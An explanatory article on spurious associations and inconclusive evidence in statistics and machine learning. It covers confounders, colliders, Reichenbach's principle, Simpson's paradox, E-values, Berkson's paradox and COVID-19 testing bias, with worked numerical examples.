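# Spurious causal associations and inconclusive evidence in statistics and machine learning

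## What do "spurious association" and "inconclusive evidence" mean?

A spurious association is a statistical link between two variables that does not come from either one causing the other. In the textbook example, the mercury in a barometer often falls before a storm, so watching it helps forecast the weather. But the barometer doesn't influence the weather; a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both the falling mercury and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) points out that if the barometer is broken and the mercury stays put when the pressure drops, the storm is just as likely.

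This matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome or know whether the pattern will still hold next year or in another place, though it doesn't matter much for forecasting.

### Association, intervention and causal graphs

Two events are associated when the probability that both occur differs from the product of their separate probabilities: P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B). Variables with many values are associated when this is true of at least one pair of their values. The relationship may be straight or curved, strong or weak. In its narrower technical sense, "correlation" means a coefficient for straight-line relationships, but many writers, including Bell and Wang (2026) in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use it for any observed relationship.

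The philosopher Hans Reichenbach illustrated association with a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the food is tainted one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after a tainted meal and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated.

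The same example can illustrate an intervention. On a night when the leading man is well, the leading lady's risk is about 12%, since his good health suggests that the food was fine. Suppose the manager instead gives him a medicine that keeps him well whatever he eats. His health is then no longer evidence about the food, and her risk is back at 17%. Setting a variable from outside in this way is called an intervention, written do(X = x), and it can give a different answer from observing that X = x. A causal effect is the change in one variable that results from setting another to a different value. His health has no causal effect on hers, although the two are associated.

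A causal graph records such facts as a diagram. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. Intervening on X changes the distribution of Y, but intervening on Y does not change X. The arrow does not show the size or shape of the effect, as *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure* notes. Three small graphs are enough to explain most of this subject.

| Middle variable | Example | Are the outer two associated? | With the middle one fixed? |
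|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder, a common cause | mercury falls ← pressure drops → storm | Yes | No |
| Mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect | tainted food → leading man ill → understudy performs | Yes | No |
| Collider, a common effect | battery charged → car starts ← starter motor works | No | Yes |

Fixing the middle variable means looking only at cases where it has one value, or comparing cases within each of its values. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, an introduction to these diagrams for medical researchers, calls both "conditioning" rather than "controlling for", which can suggest that the procedure achieves more than it does. The confounder and the mediator give the same pair of answers, so those answers cannot show which of the two the middle variable is.

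In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) use the example of a car mechanic to explain the collider, which is the unusual case. Among cars in general, the state of the battery is unrelated to the state of the starter motor. But the mechanic sees only cars that would not start. If only those two parts can fail, a car in the workshop with a charged battery must have a dead starter motor. The association is real among the cars in the workshop, but neither part affects the other.

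### Where associations come from

An association in a data set can have six sources: X causes Y, Y causes X, a confounder causes both, selection, chance, or a fault in measuring or processing the data. Several can operate at once.

When Y causes X, the relationship is usually called reverse causation. People who take painkillers report more pain than people who do not, largely because pain leads people to take painkillers. This association is causal, so it is not spurious in the strict sense, but it will badly mislead someone who takes it as evidence that painkillers cause pain.

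Selection bias arises when inclusion in the data depends on the variables under study or on their causes, as in the mechanic's workshop. In *Retrieving the Baby*, Price (2026) uses the decimal digits of π and e to show that this distortion can occur without any causation. If we compare the digits position by position and keep only the positions where at least one is even, an odd digit in π guarantees an even digit in e. Selection can also hide an association. Price imagines two rare diseases that affect only people with a Y chromosome. The diseases are associated in the whole population, but a clinic that treats only people with a Y chromosome will miss the association because all its patients share the common cause.

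Chance is the most likely cause of a spurious association when the sample is small or when the association was found after a long search. Someone who compares thousands of pairs of variables will find some that are closely correlated just by chance. Bell and Wang give the example of a correlation between the phase of the moon and air pollution that disappears in a fresh sample.

Faults in measurement or processing are harder to spot, because a new sample from the same instrument repeats them. If one overheating circuit feeds two sensors, their readings will rise and fall together regardless of how the quantities they are supposed to measure change. The circuit is a common cause of the readings, but it does not affect either quantity.

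### Reichenbach's principle and its exceptions

Reichenbach turned the reasoning about barometers and actors into a general rule in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. Suppose that A and B occur together more often than their separate probabilities imply. Then, according to his common cause principle, A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case C must make both A and B more probable, and it must also "screen off" one from the other. That means that A and B are independent given C,

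P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

and that they are independent given the absence of C as well. Someone who already knows about C learns nothing more about B from A.

Tainted food passes the test. After a bad meal, both actors are ill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and after a good one, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The food is bad one night in ten, so the overall probability that both are ill is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073. This matches the 7.3% above, so the food accounts for the entire association.

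The principle lets researchers infer from a pattern that some cause exists. It has gaps, though, and the largest for work with data is selection. Chen and colleagues observe that the principle holds only when there is no hidden selection, an assumption that people often leave unstated. They prove a wider version within structural causal models, in which an equation computes each variable from its causes and random noise. In this version, if two variables are dependent, then one causes the other, they have a common cause, they are subject to hidden selection, or some combination of these is true.

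The common cause principle also doesn't cover chance associations, because it concerns probabilities and a sample supplies only frequencies. It doesn't cover associations that hold by definition either. A dart that lands in the bullseye has also landed on the board, and no common cause screens off one event from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the principle must be restricted to distinct events, and that nobody has found an easy way to define "distinct". The principle does apply to associations produced by faulty measurement, where it leads to a common cause of the two sets of readings, but it will mislead an analyst who mistakes the readings for the quantities being measured.

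Philosophers have argued longest about quantities that drift over time. Sea levels in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, but nobody thinks the two are connected. Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices*, treats this as a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle and argues that attempts to save the principle fail. The standard reply is that yearly sea levels are not independent draws from a stable distribution, so their match with bread prices is a feature of the sample and not a probabilistic correlation. The reply is fair, but it might also rule out Reichenbach's own example of the acting troupe, since an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Whoever is right about the principle, a shared upward trend is very weak evidence of a causal connection.

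Another disputed exception comes from physics. Measurements on entangled particles are correlated in a way that no ordinary common cause can screen off, and Price's main thesis is that these correlations are also effects of selection.

### Inconclusive, inscrutable and misguided evidence

"Spurious" describes how an association came about, while "inconclusive evidence" describes what people can conclude from it. Brent Mittelstadt and co-authors introduced the term "inconclusive evidence" in a 2016 survey of the ethics of algorithms, which sorted the concerns in the literature into six types, three of which concern evidence. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* later repeated the survey's definitions almost unchanged.

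On this definition, evidence is inconclusive when an algorithm reaches its conclusions through inferential statistics or machine learning, and so produces knowledge that is probable but uncertain. These methods can find significant correlations, but correlations are seldom enough to establish causation, so they may not justify acting on the connection, depending on the decision. The definition combines uncertainty about a result with lack of support for a causal claim, and these two weaknesses can occur separately. A randomised trial with forty patients addresses a causal question but leaves a lot of uncertainty about the answer. A century of barometer readings leaves hardly any doubt that falling mercury precedes storms, but doesn't support the idea that it causes them.

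Evidence is inscrutable when people cannot follow or check how the data led to the conclusion, because the system is too complex or because they cannot see the data. Evidence is misguided when the data are unreliable or biased, since a conclusion can be only as reliable and neutral as the data behind it. For example, a bank's model might turn down a loan application. The evidence is inconclusive if the model relies on a pattern among past borrowers that may have nothing to do with why people default. It is inscrutable if no one at the bank can work out which facts about the applicant counted. It is misguided if the bank's records list repaid loans as defaults, and the same refusal can have all three problems.

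The line between inconclusive and misguided evidence is less clear than this suggests. In *The Ethics of Algorithms*, an update of the 2016 survey, Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues count patterns that stem from poor or manipulated datasets as inconclusive evidence, so their category overlaps considerably with misguided evidence. This overlap seems hard to avoid, because bad data can produce associations, and an analyst who doesn't know the data are bad just sees a pattern.

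The Council of Europe page notes that causal knowledge is often about populations, while decisions affect individuals. This difficulty would remain even if the causal question were settled. In the theatre troupe example, tainted food does cause the actors' joint illnesses, and on a night when both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 0.88. A manager who blamed the cook every time both were ill would be wrong about one time in eight.

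### What machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Machine-learning papers seldom apply that criterion, because their models typically learn from a fixed dataset, where nobody can intervene, and researchers tend to investigate a correlation only after it has made a model fail. In machine learning, a spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of the input that predicts the right label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

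Bell and Wang studied what these researchers mean by the word. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They found 49 relevant papers in a random sample of 200, and added 16 more that they found through the bibliographies. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then agreed on a set of categories. They and an assistant applied the categories to the other 513 papers and found 222 more relevant ones, for a final sample of 287. Four criteria covered nearly all the reasoning they found, and a paper could use several.

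| Criterion | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers out of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on data it has not seen | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a human would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| Causal definition, for comparison | are causal | 12 (4%) |

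The 4% probably understates interest in causation across machine learning, since the search would miss a paper that uses "confounding" but never "spurious correlation". The figure is still strikingly low for papers that do use the term.

The criteria often agree. Bell and Wang cite a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues of a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals. The model relied on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, whose position differs slightly between hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the state of the lungs, relying on it may not work at another hospital, no physician would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

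In other cases, a correlation may meet the standard of generalizability but fail the standard of harm. Abusive posts online mention minority groups unusually often, so a filter that treats such mentions as a warning sign is using a stable correlation. But it will also flag harmless posts in which people mention their own identity.

Each criterion also depends on a choice that papers tend to leave unstated. No correlation holds under all conditions, so requiring one to generalize means little unless researchers specify the conditions, which Bell and Wang found they rarely do. Relevance depends on the task. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, shows an angler holding up the catch. The angler is irrelevant only because the label refers to the fish. Using human-likeness as a criterion means assuming that all people see alike,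 which cross-cultural research on perception contradicts, and in medical diagnosis developers often want a system that does better than people. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends on who is judging. That seems right about how machine-learning researchers use the word, but it is not true of the statistical sense, because whether one thing causes another does not depend on what a developer expects.

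In their example of tides and moonlight, a correlation is spurious in one sense but not the other. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the peak brightness of the night, so tidal range and night-time light are correlated. By the statistical definition the correlation is spurious, because changing the tide would not change the light. But the correlation passes the test of generalizability, because it is as stable as the moon's orbit, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. An intervention can make such a model fail. If someone builds a barrage across an estuary, the tidal range behind it shrinks but the moonlight doesn't change, so the model's predictions there will be wrong.

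## Why can data alone leave the cause undecided?

We know from physics that moonlight does not drive the tides, but we lack such background knowledge for most data sets. Records of two variables may fit several causal explanations equally well, and in that case collecting more records of the same kind will not help us choose between them.

### Different causes, identical data

Suppose X and Y each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. At least three mechanisms could have produced X and Y. In the equations below, Z and the noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian variables with the same mean and standard deviation.

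| Mechanism | Equations | Effect of raising X by 1 | Effect of raising Y by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = e₁, Y = 0.6X + 0.8e₂ | Y rises by 0.6 | none on X |
| Y causes X | Y = e₁, X = 0.6Y + 0.8e₂ | none on Y | X rises by 0.6 |
| Z causes both | X = 0.775Z + 0.632e₁, Y = 0.775Z + 0.632e₂ | none on Y | none on X |

The means, standard deviations and correlation coefficient determine a joint Gaussian distribution. All three mechanisms share these values, so no statistical test on X and Y can distinguish them. Someone who observes X = 1 should predict Y = 0.6 in every case. The difference appears only when someone sets X from outside, which changes Y under the first mechanism but not under the other two.

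A direct effect combined with a common cause can fit the data equally well. For example, X might lower Y by 0.2 per unit while a common cause, Z, contributes 0.8 to the correlation, so the true effect has the opposite sign from the association. The data don't determine Z either, because nobody has observed it. Gaussian variables are a hard case. With some other distributions, an analyst who assumes a straight-line relationship and independent noise can work out which variable is the cause, but the answer depends on those assumptions being right.

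A lack of association doesn't prove a lack of effect either. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which half the patients take a treatment, and the recovery rate is 50% both among those who take it and among those who don't. The treatment may have no effect, but the same figures would arise if a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment and none of that quarter took it. In that case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

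### Seeing, intervening and imagining

The hierarchy in that paper's title comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions into three levels. The first is about seeing, such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. The second is about intervening, such as whether taking an aspirin will make my headache go away. The third is about imagining alternatives, such as whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

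Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which one drug looks very different at each of the three levels. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Most of these patients also develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest.

At the level of seeing, the drug appears very effective, since 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. At the level of intervening, it appears harmful, since 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The third level shows that these results differ because doctors were giving the drug to the right people. Among untreated patients, it would have saved only about 2% of those who died and killed about nine in ten of those who survived.

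The authors could calculate all this because they wrote the equations. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that when the equations are unknown, the facts at one level do not determine the facts at the next for almost every structural causal model. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

Observational data alone never determine what an intervention would do, because a rival causal model can always fit the same data. If the variables are associated, the rival model can attribute all the associations to a single hidden cause, so that no observed variable affects any other. If the variables are independent, the rival model can add an effect that never shows up in the observations, as with the treatment that nobody who needed it took.

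Experiments generally can't settle what would have happened if someone had acted differently, though there are exceptions. If Y always copies X, for example, experiments settle every such question. But suppose half the patients in each arm of a drug trial survive. The drug may have no effect on survival, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. The trial's averages fit both explanations, so they can't show whether the drug killed a particular patient who took it and died.

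Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under the theorem. An analyst can use observations to answer a question about interventions by adding assumptions about the causal graph, but the theorem shows that those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observations. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), which studies the same hierarchy, describes such assumptions as a way of ruling out rival models, sometimes based on expert knowledge.

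### Simpson's paradox

A table of recovery rates can illustrate how much depends on the graph. Suppose that 400 patients take a drug and 400 do not, with these invented results:

| Blood pressure | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120 of 300 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Low | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| All patients | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 270 of 400 (67.5%) |

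The drug looks better in both groups of patients but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because three quarters of the people who took the drug have high blood pressure, and people with high blood pressure do badly whether or not they take it. Deciding whether to recommend the drug is harder than explaining the reversal.

Suppose first that nurses measured blood pressure before treatment, and that doctors gave the drug mainly to patients with high readings. Blood pressure is then a confounder, with arrows to both the drug and recovery. The right comparison holds it fixed and weights each group by its share of all patients:

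P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, pressure) × P(pressure).

Half of the 800 patients have high blood pressure, so the formula gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% with the drug and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% without it. The drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points.

Now suppose a lottery decided who got the drug, and nurses measured blood pressure a month later. The drug has raised many patients' blood pressure, which is now a mediator on the path from drug to recovery. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would hide the harm the drug does by raising it. The bottom row therefore gives the right answer, which is that the drug lowers recovery by 15 points.

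The numbers in the table are the same in both stories. Choosing between them depends on when the nurses took their measurements and how patients came to receive the drug, and the table includes neither. Even with that information, each answer assumes that there is no other common cause.

### Chance findings in long searches

These examples treat the probabilities as known. Real samples add the problem of chance.

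A study might test 10,000 possible associations, of which 100 (1%) are real. If its tests have 80% power, they will detect about 80 of the real associations. If they also use the common 5% threshold, they will wrongly flag about 495 of the 9,900 unreal ones. About 86% of the study's 575 findings will then be false, even though nobody made a mistake and each unreal association had only a 5% chance of being flagged.

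The share of false findings depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of the candidates are real. If half were real, only about 6% of the findings would be false. If the researchers retested all 575 findings in a new sample, about 64 real and 25 false ones would pass, which would lower the false share to 28%. They could instead divide the 5% threshold by 10,000. They would then expect only 0.05 false findings in the whole search, but they would miss many more of the real associations.

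John Ioannidis made this kind of calculation famous in a 2005 article, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. In a critique with the same title, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they call the proof partly circular, because its mathematical model severely limits how much evidence any study can provide. The calculation above has a similar weakness, because it treats a result that barely passes the threshold the same as one that passes it by a huge margin. In his reply, also published under that title, Ioannidis (2007) points out that credibility in his own examples ranges from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the type of study. He still thinks that most findings are probably false outside large studies and randomized trials. Neither side thinks that a low p-value from a long search is good evidence by itself.

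### Must large databases contain meaningless patterns?

*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) argues mathematically that large databases must contain regularities due to size alone, and that most correlations in them are therefore spurious. The paper responds to Chris Anderson of *Wired* magazine, who argued in 2008 that with enough data, correlation could replace causal theories.

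One argument against predicting from past cases is that, in a deterministic system whose probabilities stay stable, almost every state will eventually recur, but the wait can be extremely long. Suppose 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and each second a ball chosen at random moves to the other urn. On average, all the balls will be back in the first urn after about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. Waiting for an exact repeat of the past is therefore impractical, but forecasters seldom need one. In this example, the number of balls in each urn soon settles close to fifty, which anyone could predict from a short record.

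The argument about size uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when order is unavoidable. Any row of nine binary digits contains three equal digits that are evenly spaced. The eight-digit row 01100110 does not, but adding a 0 puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. Similarly, any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Calude and Longo treat a correlation as a pattern of this kind. For any rule that sorts records into finitely many classes and any size of pattern, a pattern of that size must appear once the database is large enough, even if the data came from coin tosses.

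To show that most patterns are of this kind, they call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They count a string of digits as random if no program can compress it, and show that nearly all long strings are random in this sense. For instance, fewer than one in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 bits can be shortened by 13.6%.

The theorems are correct, but they don't support the conclusion as well as Calude and Longo suggest. They guarantee that some pattern will appear, but not which one, so they don't undermine a finding when the analyst specified the pattern before looking at the data. The compression argument also treats every possible string as equally likely, but real databases are not drawn at random from all possible strings. Calude and Longo took their 13.6% figure from a benchmark, where it was the average reduction in file size achieved by the best compression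 software. Almost no random string can be compressed that much, so if ordinary files routinely are, they must be very different from random strings.

"More data" can mean more variables or more observations. Adding variables creates more pairs to compare and so more chance correlations, but adding observations makes those correlations weaker. For example, 10,000 unrelated Gaussian variables form about 50 million pairs. The strongest correlation among them will typically be a little over 0.5 with 100 observations, but about 0.006 with a million. Chance among that many pairs would therefore not explain a correlation of 0.5 in the larger data set.

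Calude and Longo say they accept data analysis and object only to the idea that it can replace theory. They are right that it can't, but the Gaussian example gives a better reason. Unlimited observations would eliminate chance but still not distinguish the three mechanisms.

### Randomization and natural experiments

The surest way to separate the three mechanisms is to set X at random. If a coin flip decides who gets a treatment, nothing else, including the patients' characteristics, can influence the choice. The correlation of 0.6 would then remain if X causes Y, and disappear if Y causes X or Z causes both.

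*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) explains that a statistician can adjust for measured differences between groups, while randomization also balances differences nobody has thought of. This balance holds on average, so a small trial can still end up with more sick people in one group by chance. That is one reason to report a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data.

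Random assignment is often unethical or impossible, but events sometimes come close to it. In 1987 Darrin Lehman, Camille Wortman and Allan Williams studied people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. Drivers who cause crashes may be more likely to have had psychological problems beforehand, so the study included only crashes for which the driver was not responsible. The researchers matched the bereaved with people renewing a driving licence who had similar ages, incomes, education and families. Among the bereaved, 31% could not shake off the blues on at least three of the past seven days, compared with 10% of the matched group.

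Zhang and Small ask how large a hidden bias would have to be to undo this result. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 to 41 percentage points, so some other difference between the groups would have to make the bereaved at least 6 points more likely to feel this way even without their loss. That is possible, but hard to believe because the crash was largely a matter of luck.

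They contrast this with another 1987 study, in which women who consumed moderate amounts of caffeine in pregnancy were 2.3 times as likely to have a low-birth-weight baby. The interval ran from 1.1 to 5.2, so a hidden factor that raised the risk by just 10% would make the evidence inconclusive. The study did not measure cocaine use, for example. In a later randomized trial, switching coffee drinkers to decaffeinated coffee had no effect on birth weight.

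### Smoking and Cornfield's inequality

In the 1950s, several studies found that smokers died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers, but no one could ethically assign people to smoke in a trial. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1958 that a gene might cause both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. His objection was logically sound, because a strong enough common cause can produce any association.

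Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors asked how strong it would need to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a fraction p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, and that it multiplies the risk of cancer by g. The risk ratio, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers, would then be

(1 + p₁(g − 1)) / (1 + p₀(g − 1)).

When the gene is more common among smokers, this ratio rises with g but never exceeds p₁/p₀. Cornfield's inequality follows from this limit. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so even if every smoker carried it, at most one non-smoker in nine could. Nobody had found or suggested any such factor, so Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues concluded in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that the excess was too large to explain away.

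Fisher was partly right about a hidden common cause. In 2012 Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues reported that variants on chromosome 15 affect smoking and also affect lung cancer directly. But Zhang and Small note that, at a given level of smoking, two copies of the variant multiply the odds of cancer by only about 1.7. That effect is far too weak to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

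Historians of the dispute may give the inequality too much credit. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, writes that it dealt Fisher's hypothesis a "deathblow", but *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the hypothesis's rejection to trends over time. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, after smoking spread, and a population's genes don't change that quickly. A more direct test, not published until 1996, compared identical twins of whom only one smoked and found more lung cancer among the smokers. The two explanations are compatible, since the trends made a genetic cause of the epidemic implausible and the inequality ruled out weak confounders, genetic or not.

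### The E-value

Cornfield's inequality favours the sceptic because it sets no limit on the gene's effect on cancer. If the gene instead multiplies the risk by nine, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry it, the formula gives a risk ratio of only about 4.6.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, take both links into account. Let a be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among exposed people than unexposed people, and let b be the largest ratio by which the confounder can change the risk of the outcome. The confounder can then inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

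B = ab / (a + b − 1).

When b is very large, B is close to a, which gives Cornfield's condition again. The formula also applies to confounders with many levels and to several confounders considered together. In one large smoking study, the risk ratio was 10.73. Ding and VanderWeele calculate that a confounder with a and b both equal to 10.73 would still leave a true risk ratio of at least 1.91.

Setting a and b equal and solving for the value at which B matches the observed risk ratio RR gives the E-value:

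E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The E-value is the minimum strength with which a confounder would have to be linked to both the exposure and the outcome, beyond the factors already adjusted for, to explain the association away. If one link is weaker than this, the other must be stronger. The E-value for the smoking study is 20.95.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, recommend that observational studies of causal questions report an E-value or some other sensitivity analysis. They also show that an E-value measures something different from a p-value. Breastfeeding is associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia (p < 0.001) and with 50% lower odds of ovarian cancer in mothers (p = 0.006). There is stronger statistical evidence that the leukaemia association exists, but its E-value is only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer, so there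 is more reason to think that the ovarian cancer association is causal.

An E-value doesn't show whether a confounder strong enough to explain away the association exists. The formula also doesn't cover selection or measurement error, and *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* suggests that researchers may report E-values mainly when they are large. Zhang and Small propose using measured factors to judge how much unmeasured ones might matter. In one study, sisters who had lost a sibling completed 0.52 fewer years of education, but nobody had recorded whether the sibling who died was disabled. Having a mother who gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If a sibling's disability matters no more than that, it cannot explain the whole gap, although the remaining difference is too small to rule out sampling error.

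The yardstick is useless if the study left out the factors that matter most. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days on average, and the others about 50. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, a hidden factor would have had to account for 100 days of the difference in survival. But Cameron and Pauling had not adjusted for the stage of the disease or where it had spread, and a critic at the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their illness. Randomized trials later found that vitamin C had no effect on survival.

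## How does biased sampling create false associations, and do larger samples help?

E-values do not account for selection bias, which can create an association between unrelated variables, as it did in the car mechanic's workshop. Collecting more data in the same way does not weaken the association.

### Berkson's hospital patients

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, described how biased sampling creates false associations in hospital records, an effect statisticians now call Berkson's paradox. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, illustrates it with gallbladder inflammation and diabetes. Suppose each disease affects 10% of a town's 100,000 people, independently of the other. In a given year, each disease sends 20% of those who have it to hospital, and everyone also has a 2% chance of going for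 some other reason.

| | People in the town | Chance of admission | People in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 1,000 | 37.3% | 373 |
| Gallbladder inflammation only | 9,000 | 21.6% | 1,944 |
| Diabetes only | 9,000 | 21.6% | 1,944 |
| Neither | 81,000 | 2% | 1,620 |

In the town, 10% of people with gallbladder inflammation have diabetes, and so do 10% of people without it. In the hospital, 16% of patients with gallbladder inflammation have diabetes, compared with 55% of patients without it. A patient whose gallbladder is healthy must have come in for another reason, and that reason is often diabetes. A doctor who saw only the hospital's records might conclude that gallbladder inflammation protects people from diabetes.

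A short formula gives the size of the distortion. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Let s₁₁ be the chance that the sample includes someone with both diseases, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the chances for people with only one of them, and s₀₀ the chance for people with neither. Then

odds ratio in the sample = odds ratio in the population × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁).

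Here the last factor is 0.373 × 0.02 / (0.216 × 0.216), or 0.16. Since the odds ratio in the town is 1, the odds ratio in the hospital is 0.16.

The sign of the false association depends on how the two causes of selection combine. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that the association is negative when the causes' joint effect on inclusion is smaller than the product of their separate effects. In the hospital example, each disease alone makes admission about 11 times as likely, but both together make it only about 19 times as likely, far less than the product of about 121. If the joint effect is larger than the product, the false association is positive. There is no false association only if the two are equal.

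Selection can also push two measures of the same association in opposite directions. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* gives an example in which a database includes between 20% and 70% of patients, depending on whether they were in hospital on the eighth day of symptoms and whether they later died. The odds ratio for death, comparing patients in hospital with those who were not, is 0.375 among all patients and 0.33 in the database, which makes the association look stronger. But the risk ratio moves from 0.75 to 0.81, which makes it look weaker.

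Berkson's paradox has misled experienced researchers. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a case from the late 1950s, when Henschen, a well-known professor, used autopsy data to argue that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. The memoir's author and the physician Willem van der Linden showed with a small numerical example that the pattern could arise even if the diseases were unrelated among the living, because they carry different risks of death. The autopsies were therefore no evidence for Henschen's claim, though the example did not prove it false.

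Analysts sometimes introduce sampling bias themselves by taking a convenient sample to save time. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives a teaching example in which medical students look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are assumed to be unrelated. Students who use 10,000 randomly chosen patient records find no link, but those who use only the rheumatology clinic's records find that gout seems to protect against rheumatoid arthritis.

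### Who got a COVID-19 test?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain had few tests and gave them mainly to front-line health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care. Griffith and colleagues use this policy to show how studying only people with a test result can mislead researchers.

Suppose 10,000 people catch the virus, and 10% of them are health workers. Severe illness affects 10% of the health workers and 10% of the others, so being a health worker makes no difference to severity. The authorities test every health worker, but test other people only if they are severely ill.

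| | Infected | Severely ill | Tested | Share of tested people who are severely ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 900 | 900 | 100% |

In the test records, health workers seem to be a tenth as likely as other people to fall severely ill. Testing is a collider because both occupation and severity affect it. Even if health work actually doubled the risk, it would look protective, since 20% of the health workers in the records would be severely ill, compared with 100% of other people. The percentages would be the same with ten million infected people as with 10,000. According to Glymour, health work did look protective in early COVID-19 studies for this reason.

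Biased sampling can create false associations even when the variables under study don't influence selection. For example, health workers are more likely to be tested for COVID-19. If they also smoke more or less than other people, smoking is associated with getting a test, which is enough to distort a study of whether smoking affects the severity of the disease. Studies limited to infected people have a related problem. An infected person who lacks one risk factor for infection is more likely to have another, and if the second factor also makes the disease deadlier, the first can seem to protect against death.

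Griffith and colleagues looked for signs of such selection in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of its 486,967 participants, 1,410 had data on COVID-19 testing at the time. The researchers checked 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested, including frailty, medicines, air pollution, income and ancestry. At the threshold they used, they would expect about 5% of these associations to be false. Any of these traits could therefore be associated with infection among tested participants without having any effect on infection, though this doesn't show that any particular finding about COVID-19 was wrong.

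The data on ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, came from a different source, a British app on which members of the public reported their health, medicines and symptoms. In an early version of the data, people on these drugs had more than four times the odds of reporting COVID-19. In a larger, later version, they were about twice as likely to report an infection based on symptoms, even after adjustment for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs instead looked mildly protective.

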